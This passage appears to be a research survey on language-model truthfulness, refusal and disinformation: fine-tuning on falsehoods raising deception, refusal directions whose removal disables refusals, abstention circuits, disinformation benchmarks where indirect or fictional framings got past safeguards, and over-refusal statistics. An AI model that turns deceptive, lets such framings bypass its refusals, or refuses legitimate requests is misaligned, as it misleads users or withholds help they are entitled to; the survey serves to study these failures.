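If a model deceives in 60% of test cases before training and 72% afterwards, Δ is 0.12 / 0.4, or 0.3. The table gives averages over the training sets for six of the models.

| Model | False factual answers | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.730 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
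| Qwen3 8B | 0.320 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.001 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Ministral became much more likely to deceive, state factual errors and produce dangerous content, but it also lost some general ability, which may explain part of the change. Training on falsehoods can also make a model dishonest without making it malicious. Gemma 4 became much more deceptive but hardly more likely to state factual errors or produce dangerous content. One set of wrong mathematics answers raised deception by 0.31 on average but produced no misaligned answers on the eight questions that most studies use.

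Qwen3.8 barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA, their fine-tuning method, reached too little of the model's unusual architecture. They also used a learning rate one fifth as high as the one Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used on Qwen3.6. It is too early to conclude that newer models are immune.

Refusals may follow yet another pattern. After training on the instructed answers, Qwen3.6 complied with harmful requests slightly more often than its control in the Brexit case and slightly less often in a case about German cannabis law. Its compliance rate stayed near zero in both cases, so a model can give malicious answers to open questions and still refuse to write a scare post.

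### Would training for truth make models safer?

Even if training on falsehoods can make a model harmful, it does not follow that training on true answers will make it safer. The same internal factor would have to control both truthfulness and safety, and training on true answers would have to strengthen that factor beyond its level in the released model. There may be little room for that, because released models already give very few misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and true answers to which they already assign high probability produce only small updates.

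The benefit would also have to extend to refusing malicious requests. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are truthful but harmful, and a scaremongering post written on request doesn't mislead the user who asked for it.

There is good evidence that truthfulness on one subject carries over to others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on true or false answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the remaining questions and a separate set of misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of answers that human judges considered truthful.

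| Fine-tuning | Other TruthfulQA questions | Separate misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 15.2 | 45.3 |

On the separate set, training on false answers clearly reduced truthfulness, while the gain from training on true answers was within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether the more truthful model was also less harmful.

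OpenAI's repair of its misaligned models comes closer to such a test, since training them on correct health advice removed nearly all the malicious answers. But that training restored good behaviour that the models had recently lost, which is easier than adding more good behaviour. It also doesn't show that the truth of the advice caused the repair, because Dubiński and colleagues got similar repairs with general examples of good conversation.

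In a second test, Wang and colleagues started with the version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Fine-tuning it on correct advice or secure code lowered that rate or left it about the same. This result weakly supports the inference, because the improvement was inconsistent and the test did not measure refusals of malicious requests.

Changing a model's internal activity directly has given conflicting results. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering its internal activity towards honesty then lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The model's score on the MASK honesty test rose above its level before the bad training, but the model didn't regain all of its harmlessness.

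*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil et al., 2025) found that changing a small Llama model's internal activity to make it more truthful also weakened its refusals. The paper attributes this to parts of the network that contribute both to refusals and to false answers. The result shows that truthfulness and refusal can move in opposite directions. It doesn't show that ordinary factuality training makes models less safe, because changing internal activity directly is cruder than training on true answers.

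Nobody appears to have tested the inference directly. To do so, researchers would train copies of one model on true or neutral answers about harmless subjects, matched for style and for how much they change the model, and compare how often each copy writes the vaccine scare post.

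## What studies of model internals show

Researchers who study model internals try to find the parts of a network involved in producing a refusal or an "I don't know". The training experiments compare a model's behaviour before and after a change, but they don't show how the network produces these responses.

### How researchers look inside a network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. Each layer changes these numbers using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately.

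To look for refusal inside a model, researchers record its activations on harmful requests, such as one for the vaccine scare post, and harmless requests, such as one for an accurate leaflet. They subtract the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The difference is a direction in activation space that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. They then strengthen or weaken the activity along that direction, or change a single component, and observe whether the answer changes.

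The intervention is needed because a difference in activity may accompany refusal without causing it. For example, requests for scare posts mention fear more often than requests for leaflets do, and the subtraction also picks up that difference.

### A single direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely governed refusal. Strengthening it made the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones, with little effect on its other abilities. This suggested that refusal training had added something quite simple to the network.

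Later work found more variety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from refusing to help with a crime to asking for missing details. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The typical values may overstate the similarity, because the researchers measured ten of the 11 directions against the same pool of harmless requests, which makes those directions more alike.

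Strengthening any of these directions still had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, for example from citing policy to asking for more context. A developer who tried to stop scare posts this way would also make the model refuse the nurse who wants a leaflet.

Weakening the safety direction had less uniform effects. The models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, the technique OpenAI's researchers used to find persona features, and found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised ones. The single direction therefore describes how refusal responds to a crude intervention better than how the network represents the reasons for refusing.

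### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could refuse to write the scare post because it represents the request as harmful, or because the request resembles others it learned to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these two explanations by recording activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after markers the chat software adds.

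One study examined how models internally represented requests that they handled wrongly. When a model accepted a harmful request, its representation at the end of the user's message resembled that of other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled that of harmless requests the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. A model may therefore refuse the nurse's request for a leaflet even though it represents the request as harmless.

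To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction on a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A reader of the authors' online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, because answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The authors replied that the direction seems to promote words typical of refusals, whatever they mean in context. But if it promotes "No", an unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same. The test is better evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ than that the refusal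 direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports much more overlap between the directions for a harmful request and for the decision to refuse, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 in five models. Its refusal direction comes from the token at which the model is about to respond, while Zhao and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the end of the user's message. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, since a model's representation of harm and its tendency to refuse could be separate at first and then converge.

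If models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, the harmfulness signal can help catch requests that a model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal in Qwen2. It recognised 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model's refusals through persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The signal also barely changed when fine-tuning reversed the model's refusals, much as *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that they more reliably refuse requests they represent as harmful.

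### Which layers carry refusal

Activations show what happens while a model reads a request, but training changes the parameters. In August 2026, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, asked which parameters are responsible for refusal. They used two pairs of models, each with a safety-trained model and one with the same architecture but without that safety training. They then copied selected parameters from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many refusals this transferred.

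The table shows the results for the most thoroughly tested pair, two 7-billion-parameter models with 28 layers, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Parameters copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
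| MLPs in layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The researchers picked requests on which the two original models behaved differently, so the figures measure how much of that difference transferred to the hybrids, not how often the hybrids would refuse in general use. Copying the MLPs transferred most of the difference, including many of the needless refusals. But the MLPs also hold most of the parameters in these models, so copying them changes a model much more than copying the attention heads does.

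Zong and colleagues also argue that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11, counting from zero. They copied MLPs in blocks of four layers, adding the most useful remaining block at each step, and chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and test. The evidence for concentration is weaker than this suggests, because in two of the six cases the block only tied with others on refusals, and in one of those no single block produced any refusals. In the table, layers 8 to 11 account for 13 refusals, only slightly more than the 11 from the next-best block.

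Copying six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, but adding the last one reduced the number to 61. In the Llama pair, the corresponding step reduced refusals on one test from eight to four. Refusal in these models therefore depends on how the blocks work together, so a developer can't assume that adding more safety-trained parameters will make a model safer.

### How the training method changes refusal

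A comparison published in September 2026 examined whether different training methods produce refusals in different ways. For *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT)
- SFT on examples that also include written reasoning about whether the request is harmful
- odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from preference pairs but needs no frozen copy of the model

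The first two methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples. ORPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Differences between ORPO and the other two methods could therefore come partly from the data, although the researchers describe the data as fixed across methods.

The table shows how the trained models behaved, in percentages. The first column covers 2,000 disguised harmful requests, the second covers 420 direct and disguised ones from another test, and the third covers 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

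| Model and training | Disguised harmful requests carried out | Second harmful set carried out | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama: SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama: SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama: ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma: base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma: SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma: SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
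| Gemma: ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen: base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen: SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen: SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen: ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO did better than plain SFT on every measure in every model. Adding reasoning to SFT greatly reduced needless refusals, almost to zero in Gemma, but the models still carried out more than a third of the disguised harmful requests. The rates of needless refusal are approximate, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases.

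#### What changed inside the models

In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. The written reasoning is the likely cause, since this pattern appeared in two models that are built differently.

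Nguyen, Dras and Naseem then measured how much individual components promoted or suppressed refusal by intervening on each one, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from one attention head, which suppressed refusal (−0.33 on a normalised scale). After SFT with reasoning, a late MLP that promoted refusal dominated (+0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, while after SFT with reasoning the effects were uneven and MLPs dominated. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects whatever the training method.

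The training method therefore changed how these models produced refusals, but the change depended on the model. Some details are uncertain. Resampling the requests considerably changed the ranking of Gemma's components after SFT or ORPO, with correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39. Between two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma, 18 of 256 harmless requests switched from refusal to compliance.

#### Three properties that no method combined

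Nguyen, Dras and Naseem argue that refusal training should give a model three properties:

- **Distribution:** refusal does not depend on a few fragile components.
- **Separability:** strengthening refusal does not damage the model's other abilities.
- **Correctability:** a developer can fix a fault in the model's refusals by changing a small part of it.

Llama failed on separability. When the researchers strengthened refusal across whole layers of the SFT version, its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the strength reduced it to zero. Llama's original score was already low, since guessing among four options would score 25%. Gemma's scores stayed roughly stable under similar interventions, while Qwen's either stayed stable or fell sharply, depending on which layers the researchers changed.

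Altering single attention heads failed to correct the models' behavior. Changing the most influential head in the SFT version of Llama made the model repeat itself. Changing one head in the SFT version of Gemma did little, probably because the other heads compensated. Interventions on whole layers worked better. In the version of Gemma trained with reasoning, strengthening refusal in the layers where harmful and harmless requests differed most reduced compliance with disguised harmful requests by 18.8 percentage points. Strengthening it in the later layers that most directly affected the answer reduced compliance by only 5.8 points.

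A plausible reason that distribution and correctability conflict is that when many components each contribute a little to refusal, damaging or repairing any one of them has little effect. The researchers call the overall result a "trilemma", which is too strong for three methods tested on three models. They also fault ORPO for needless refusals and SFT with reasoning for having to generate extra text, but a model could have either fault and still meet all three of their conditions. Gemma kept its knowledge score after ORPO, which is what separability requires.

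### Is refusal a separate module?

Two findings suggest, but do not establish, that safety training only attaches a filter to an otherwise unchanged model. Researchers can turn refusal up or down while leaving most other abilities intact, and training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, considers this evidence and accepts that interventions have shown refusal to be modular in particular models, but states that this "does not show that safety as a whole is merely an appended filter".

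This distinction matters because these experiments mostly measure refusals. A safe model also has to correct false premises, admit uncertainty and avoid deceiving users, and a direction that controls refusal may have little effect on these behaviors. How often a model deceives and how often it produces dangerous content can also change separately, as they did in Gemma 4 after training on falsehoods.

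Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against generalising findings about particular layers or components beyond the models tested. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differed after identical training, which supports that warning. Apart from the 2024 work on the refusal direction, most of these studies use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The methods require access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers can't use them to check the refusals of closed commercial models.

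### Answering or abstaining

Similar methods can help explain why a model invents an answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the information to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no known answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison.

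The researchers used the scores that a model gives to the possible first tokens of its answer. They collected tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence", and treated all others as beginning an answer. They then calculated a margin:

Δ(x) = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

Suppose a user asks for the infertility rate among vaccinated women in one small town. If the highest-scoring token that begins an answer scores 14 and the highest-scoring token that begins an abstention scores 11, the margin is 3. Because probabilities grow exponentially with the score, the model is about 20 times as likely to begin with the answering token. A negative margin would favour abstention. The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

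When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was also higher for the answerable question 81% of the time on average. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. The models had some internal signal that they should abstain, but it was often too weak to stop them from answering.

#### Finding the components

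To find the components responsible, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, without changing the model's own parameters. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. Gates on irrelevant components followed the pressure, while gates on components that affected the margin resisted it. The researchers call the resisting components, a median of 5.2% of the total, the commit-abstain circuit.

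Components that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstention in later ones. Even when a model abstained, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. When a model answered but should have abstained, the fall came later and was too small to prevent the answer.

Interventions broadly supported this account. Moderately strengthening the abstention components reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering components had the opposite effect. When the researchers amplified each group far beyond its normal range, the answering components nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but the abstention components never eliminated unsupported answers.

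Removing the answering components also made the models answer more often, which doesn't fit a simple contest between the two groups. The removal switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The answering components therefore seem to help a model tell the two kinds of question apart, as well as encouraging it to answer.

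The researchers also trained a small separate network to decide, from the activity of the circuit's components, whether the model should abstain. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin alone, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network was right only about 69% of the time when it used randomly chosen components outside the circuit, so the choice of components mattered.

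The study covers only questions that the model had no basis for answering, so it doesn't explain imitative falsehoods such as the infertility myth.

### Where refusal and abstention overlap

Refusing to write a scare post and declining to guess an infertility rate can look alike, and they may share some internal mechanisms. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for separate directions for harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions about things the model couldn't know. To limit other differences, they compared pairs of requests built from the same template, such as a question about the author of a real novel and one about the author of an invented novel.

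In Qwen3 4B, the directions for harmful requests, missing knowledge and ambiguity each changed how often the model abstained. The directions overlapped only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.19 between harmful requests and missing knowledge and 0.09 between harmful requests and ambiguity. But weakening the direction for harmful requests also affected questions unrelated to safety. When asked who played a non-existent film character, the unaltered model reasoned that it didn't recall the character. With that direction weakened, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

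A developer who weakens refusals to make a model less overcautious could therefore also make it hallucinate more. Weakening the ambiguity direction, however, barely changed refusals of harmful requests. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, on requests built the same way as those they used to find the directions.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described a mechanism that seems to work in the opposite order from the commit-abstain circuit. The model they studied declined to answer by default, until features representing a familiar person or thing suppressed that default. If those features became active when the model didn't know the answer, it hallucinated. In the commit-abstain circuit, the tendency to answer builds up first and abstention has to overcome it. Different models may have learned different mechanisms, or the two studies may have captured different stages of the same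 process. Comparing the circuit before and after training such as TruthRL would show whether rewarding abstention strengthens the late correction or weakens the early tendency to answer, but nobody has done this yet.

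## Tests of whether models write disinformation on request

Outside researchers can test closed commercial models by asking them to write disinformation and measuring the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Published rates for recent OpenAI models range from zero to more than half, depending partly on which requests the researchers sent and what they counted as compliance.

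### How researchers build such a test

Researchers start with a list of claims. Well-known myths, such as the claim that the HPV vaccine causes infertility, are an easy test because the training text probably contains many rebuttals. Claims that are only a week old are a harder test. The researchers then write prompts that ask for content promoting each claim, such as a news article or a social media post.

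Next, people or another language model judge the answers. Sorting them into "wrote a post" and "refused" is too crude. A model asked for the vaccine scare post might write one that reports what the studies found instead of spreading the claim, or it might add an invented statistic that makes the claim worse.

The researchers also need to send similar requests about harmless claims. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

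### InfoOps Bench

InfoOps Bench, published by Quelle and colleagues in July 2026, takes its claims from a system that monitors outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. The system collects about a million items a week, and software extracts the claims and removes duplicates. A language model then rates how much harm each claim would do if it were false and widely believed. A claim that a government is about to declare nationwide martial law would get the maximum score of 10. The test includes only high-harm claims and adds new ones every week, so developers can't train their models on a fixed list.

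The researchers sent each claim to 17 models from eight providers, without giving the models web search. They used four prompts, ranging from a plain request for a social media post to more manipulative wordings. None of the prompts mentioned disinformation or where the claim came from.

Mistral Small 3.1 classified each answer by whether it amplified, preserved, weakened or omitted the claim. Only answers that amplified or preserved the claim count as compliance. Suppose a model answers four prompts about the HPV vaccine. One answer repeats the infertility claim, one adds an invented hospital report, one mentions only that "some parents have concerns", and one is a refusal. The first two count, so the compliance rate is 50%. On a sample that people also labelled, Mistral's labels matched theirs on compliance 92.3% of the time and on the exact category 84.6% of the time.

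The table gives compliance rates (%) for seven of the models. The last two columns come from control experiments on harmless political claims and on well-documented criticism of China. GPT-5.4 Mini is no longer in the weekly test but remains in the controls.

| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless political claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
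| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34 | 96 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. Mistral's three Ministral models have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and all complied 88% to 91% of the time. They also made the claim worse in more than 60% of their answers. In one case, Ministral 8B added an accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" to the original claim.

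GPT-5.6 Sol never amplified a claim, but it never refused to write a post either. It kept the claim intact in 44.5% of its answers, weakened it in 35.4%, and left it out of the remaining 20% or so. This resembles a safe completion, but how safe it looks depends on whether weakened claims count as compliance. If they did, Sol's compliance rate would rise to 80%, Opus 5's to 33% and Haiku's to 12%.

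The models complied with the plain request more often than with any of the other three prompts, so an operator would need no special skill to get usable posts from most of these models.

A model can comply without writing a falsehood. An automatic fact-checker removes claims it labels true from the scores, but it can make mistakes, and misleading, mixed and unverifiable claims remain. Some state-linked claims are predictions, such as that Ukraine cannot win the war. Quelle and colleagues reply that a model still helps a state campaign when it turns a claim into a shareable post, even if the claim is accurate. That is a reasonable definition of misuse, but it makes the test a poor measure of truthfulness. The models also couldn't look anything up, so they often had to judge a new claim by how plausible it sounded.

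### What a low compliance rate can mean

The harmless control consists of 50 plain facts, such as the fact that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote posts promoting 96% of these facts but only 34% of the state-linked claims, so it seems to distinguish between the two. It also carried out 78% of the China-critical requests, on subjects such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests, which shows that it was not simply avoiding serious accusations against governments.

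Claude Haiku 4.5 had an almost equally wide gap between harmless and state-linked claims, but it complied with only 70% of the harmless requests. Its low rate on state-linked claims therefore partly reflects a general caution about political posts. The other 30% includes more than refusals, because Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Ministral 14B promoted nearly every claim, harmless or not.

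Quelle and colleagues conclude that resistance to propaganda is partly related to refusing harmless requests. This link depends heavily on the three Claude models, which complied with 70% to 72% of the harmless requests, while every other model in the controls complied with at least 88%. OpenAI's models all complied with at least 95%, yet their compliance rates on state-linked claims ranged from 34% to 62%. A developer can evidently make a model more resistant to propaganda without making it avoid politics.

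Opus 5's results are harder to interpret because it complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the harmless ones. Some of the 13-point difference could be chance, since each control has only 50 claims and four prompts per claim, which gives a rate of 70% a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points.

Political censorship can also lower a compliance rate. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote 88% of the harmless posts but only 24% of the China-critical ones, about the same as its rate for state-linked claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 67% of the posts promoting state-linked claims but only 18% of those presenting documented criticism of China. Chinese origin alone doesn't explain these low rates, since GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote 92% of the China-critical posts.

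The control shows that Kimi avoids criticism of China, but not how much this lowers its rate on state-linked claims. Claims from Chinese state media are unlikely to criticise China. Comparing Kimi's answers to Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims separately would help to measure the effect.

### Health disinformation on consumer platforms

InfoOps Bench sends requests directly to the models, but most people use chatbots through a website or app. For *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested six of these platforms over four days in November 2025. They used 90 prompts about six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that sunscreen causes cancer. Thirty prompts asked for the disinformation directly. The other 60 used two indirect framings, which the researchers call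 characterization and fictionalization.

An answer counted as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer. Two researchers judged every answer and never disagreed. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced disinformation.

| Platform and model | Direct | Characterization | Fictionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
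| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 100 | 93 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47 | 70 | 83 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63 | 33 | 83 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47 | 93 | 80 |

Gemini refused every direct request and complied with nearly every indirect one. A researcher who tested only direct requests would have rated it as safe as Claude. For the same reason, a test set full of words that signal malice can overstate a model's safety.

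Claude and ChatGPT produced no disinformation in 90 attempts each. Even if the prompts were a random sample of such requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study also included no harmless requests for comparison, so it doesn't show whether either platform would refuse a nurse who wanted an accurate leaflet about vaccines.

Modi and colleagues compared the results of the direct requests with those of a 2023 test. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot had both produced disinformation in 2023 but no longer did. Microsoft's Copilot had refused every direct request in 2023 but carried out almost half in the newer test, so newer versions of a platform are not always safer.

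ChatGPT's score of zero looks much better than the 44% to 54% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored on InfoOps Bench, but both the model versions and the tests differ. The health myths are old and widely debunked, while the state-linked claims were new. ChatGPT may also have protections that OpenAI doesn't apply when researchers or businesses send requests directly to a model.

### Elections and targeted audiences

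Most tests ask for a single post or article, but a real campaign also needs false accounts to spread its articles and reply to posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024; published in *PLoS ONE* in 2025) introduces DisElect, a test that covers all of these steps. It has 2,200 prompts about UK politics, half on false voting information and half on claims about members of parliament, plus 50 harmless election questions.

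Only three of the 13 models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused harmless questions, but Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none of them. It is therefore an exception to Williams and colleagues' finding that models which refused the malicious prompts also refused harmless ones. All of these models are now old, so the refusal rates are mainly of historical interest.

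The study's more lasting finding is that refusals can be politically uneven. The three models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the target was a woman rather than a man, or a Labour MP rather than a Conservative. A model with this pattern would protect some politicians better than others, and an average refusal rate would not show this.

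Many of the prompts are also not clearly harmful by themselves. One in 11 asks only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a named town, and some ask for a story about an MP approving a nuclear power station. Nothing in these requests shows that they belong to a disinformation campaign, so counting every answer as a failure makes the models look worse than they are.

Campaigns also adapt their messages to different audiences. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation* (2025), Leite, Arora and colleagues had eight models write about 1.6 million short texts promoting 324 false narratives in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Some prompts specified the reader's country, generation and political leaning.

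Specifying an audience raised average compliance from 78.2% to 82.2%. The increase was largest in English, from 75.6% to 83.5%, and almost zero in Hindi. Gemma's rate rose by 10 percentage points, while Llama's fell slightly. Safety training therefore did not fully carry over to requests that differed only in the intended reader. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the four open ones apart from Mistral's have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current models may comply at quite different rates.

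### Measuring over-refusal

The harmless controls in these tests are small and cover only politics. Other researchers have built separate tests of over-refusal, which count how many harmless requests a model declines because they resemble harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study from the data company Scale AI, cites two such tests. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS also measures whether people can get past a model's refusals.

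The result depends on who decides whether a request is harmless. In the multilingual test by Neuwinger and colleagues, human reviewers rejected about a third of the "harmless" labels. Campbell, Kale and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) by using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers, so everyone who wrote a request had a legitimate reason for it.

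Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these requests, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers chose to represent safety-focused models, refused 19.5%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software, but zero for requests about reading system logs.

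Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" drew refusals 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the rate for other requests. Campbell's blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. But the published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such words and that those requests account for roughly one refusal in eight, so most refusals must have had another cause.

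The study's own analysis suggests that the models refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only whether a request contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.827.

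Models refused 21.8% of requests that included an explanation that the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove the explanation, the rate fell to 13.7%. The rewording test is better evidence that the explanation caused refusals than the comparison between different requests, although rewording may have changed other things too. Campbell and colleagues highlight a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both attack terms and an explanation, but by their figures that group contained only about ten requests, so the percentage is too imprecise to be useful.

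A student defending a network and an attacker pretending to be one can give the same reason for a request. Attackers can easily misuse a model that always accepts this reason, but refusing everyone who gives it would fail people with a legitimate need. Safe completions are meant to ease this conflict by offering partial help, but a defender analysing a particular piece of malware may need the details that partial help leaves out.

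### Developers' own figures

Companies usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, responded acceptably to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 had refused 0.05% of the harmless requests.

Even such low rates of refusing harmless requests can matter, because most people who ask about sensitive topics mean no harm. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious and that the model refuses 99.78% of those. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse about 100 malicious ones. At Opus 4.5's rate, it would also refuse 230 harmless ones, so about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. At Sonnet 4.5's rate, it would refuse 50 harmless ones, and a third of its refusals would be mistakes.

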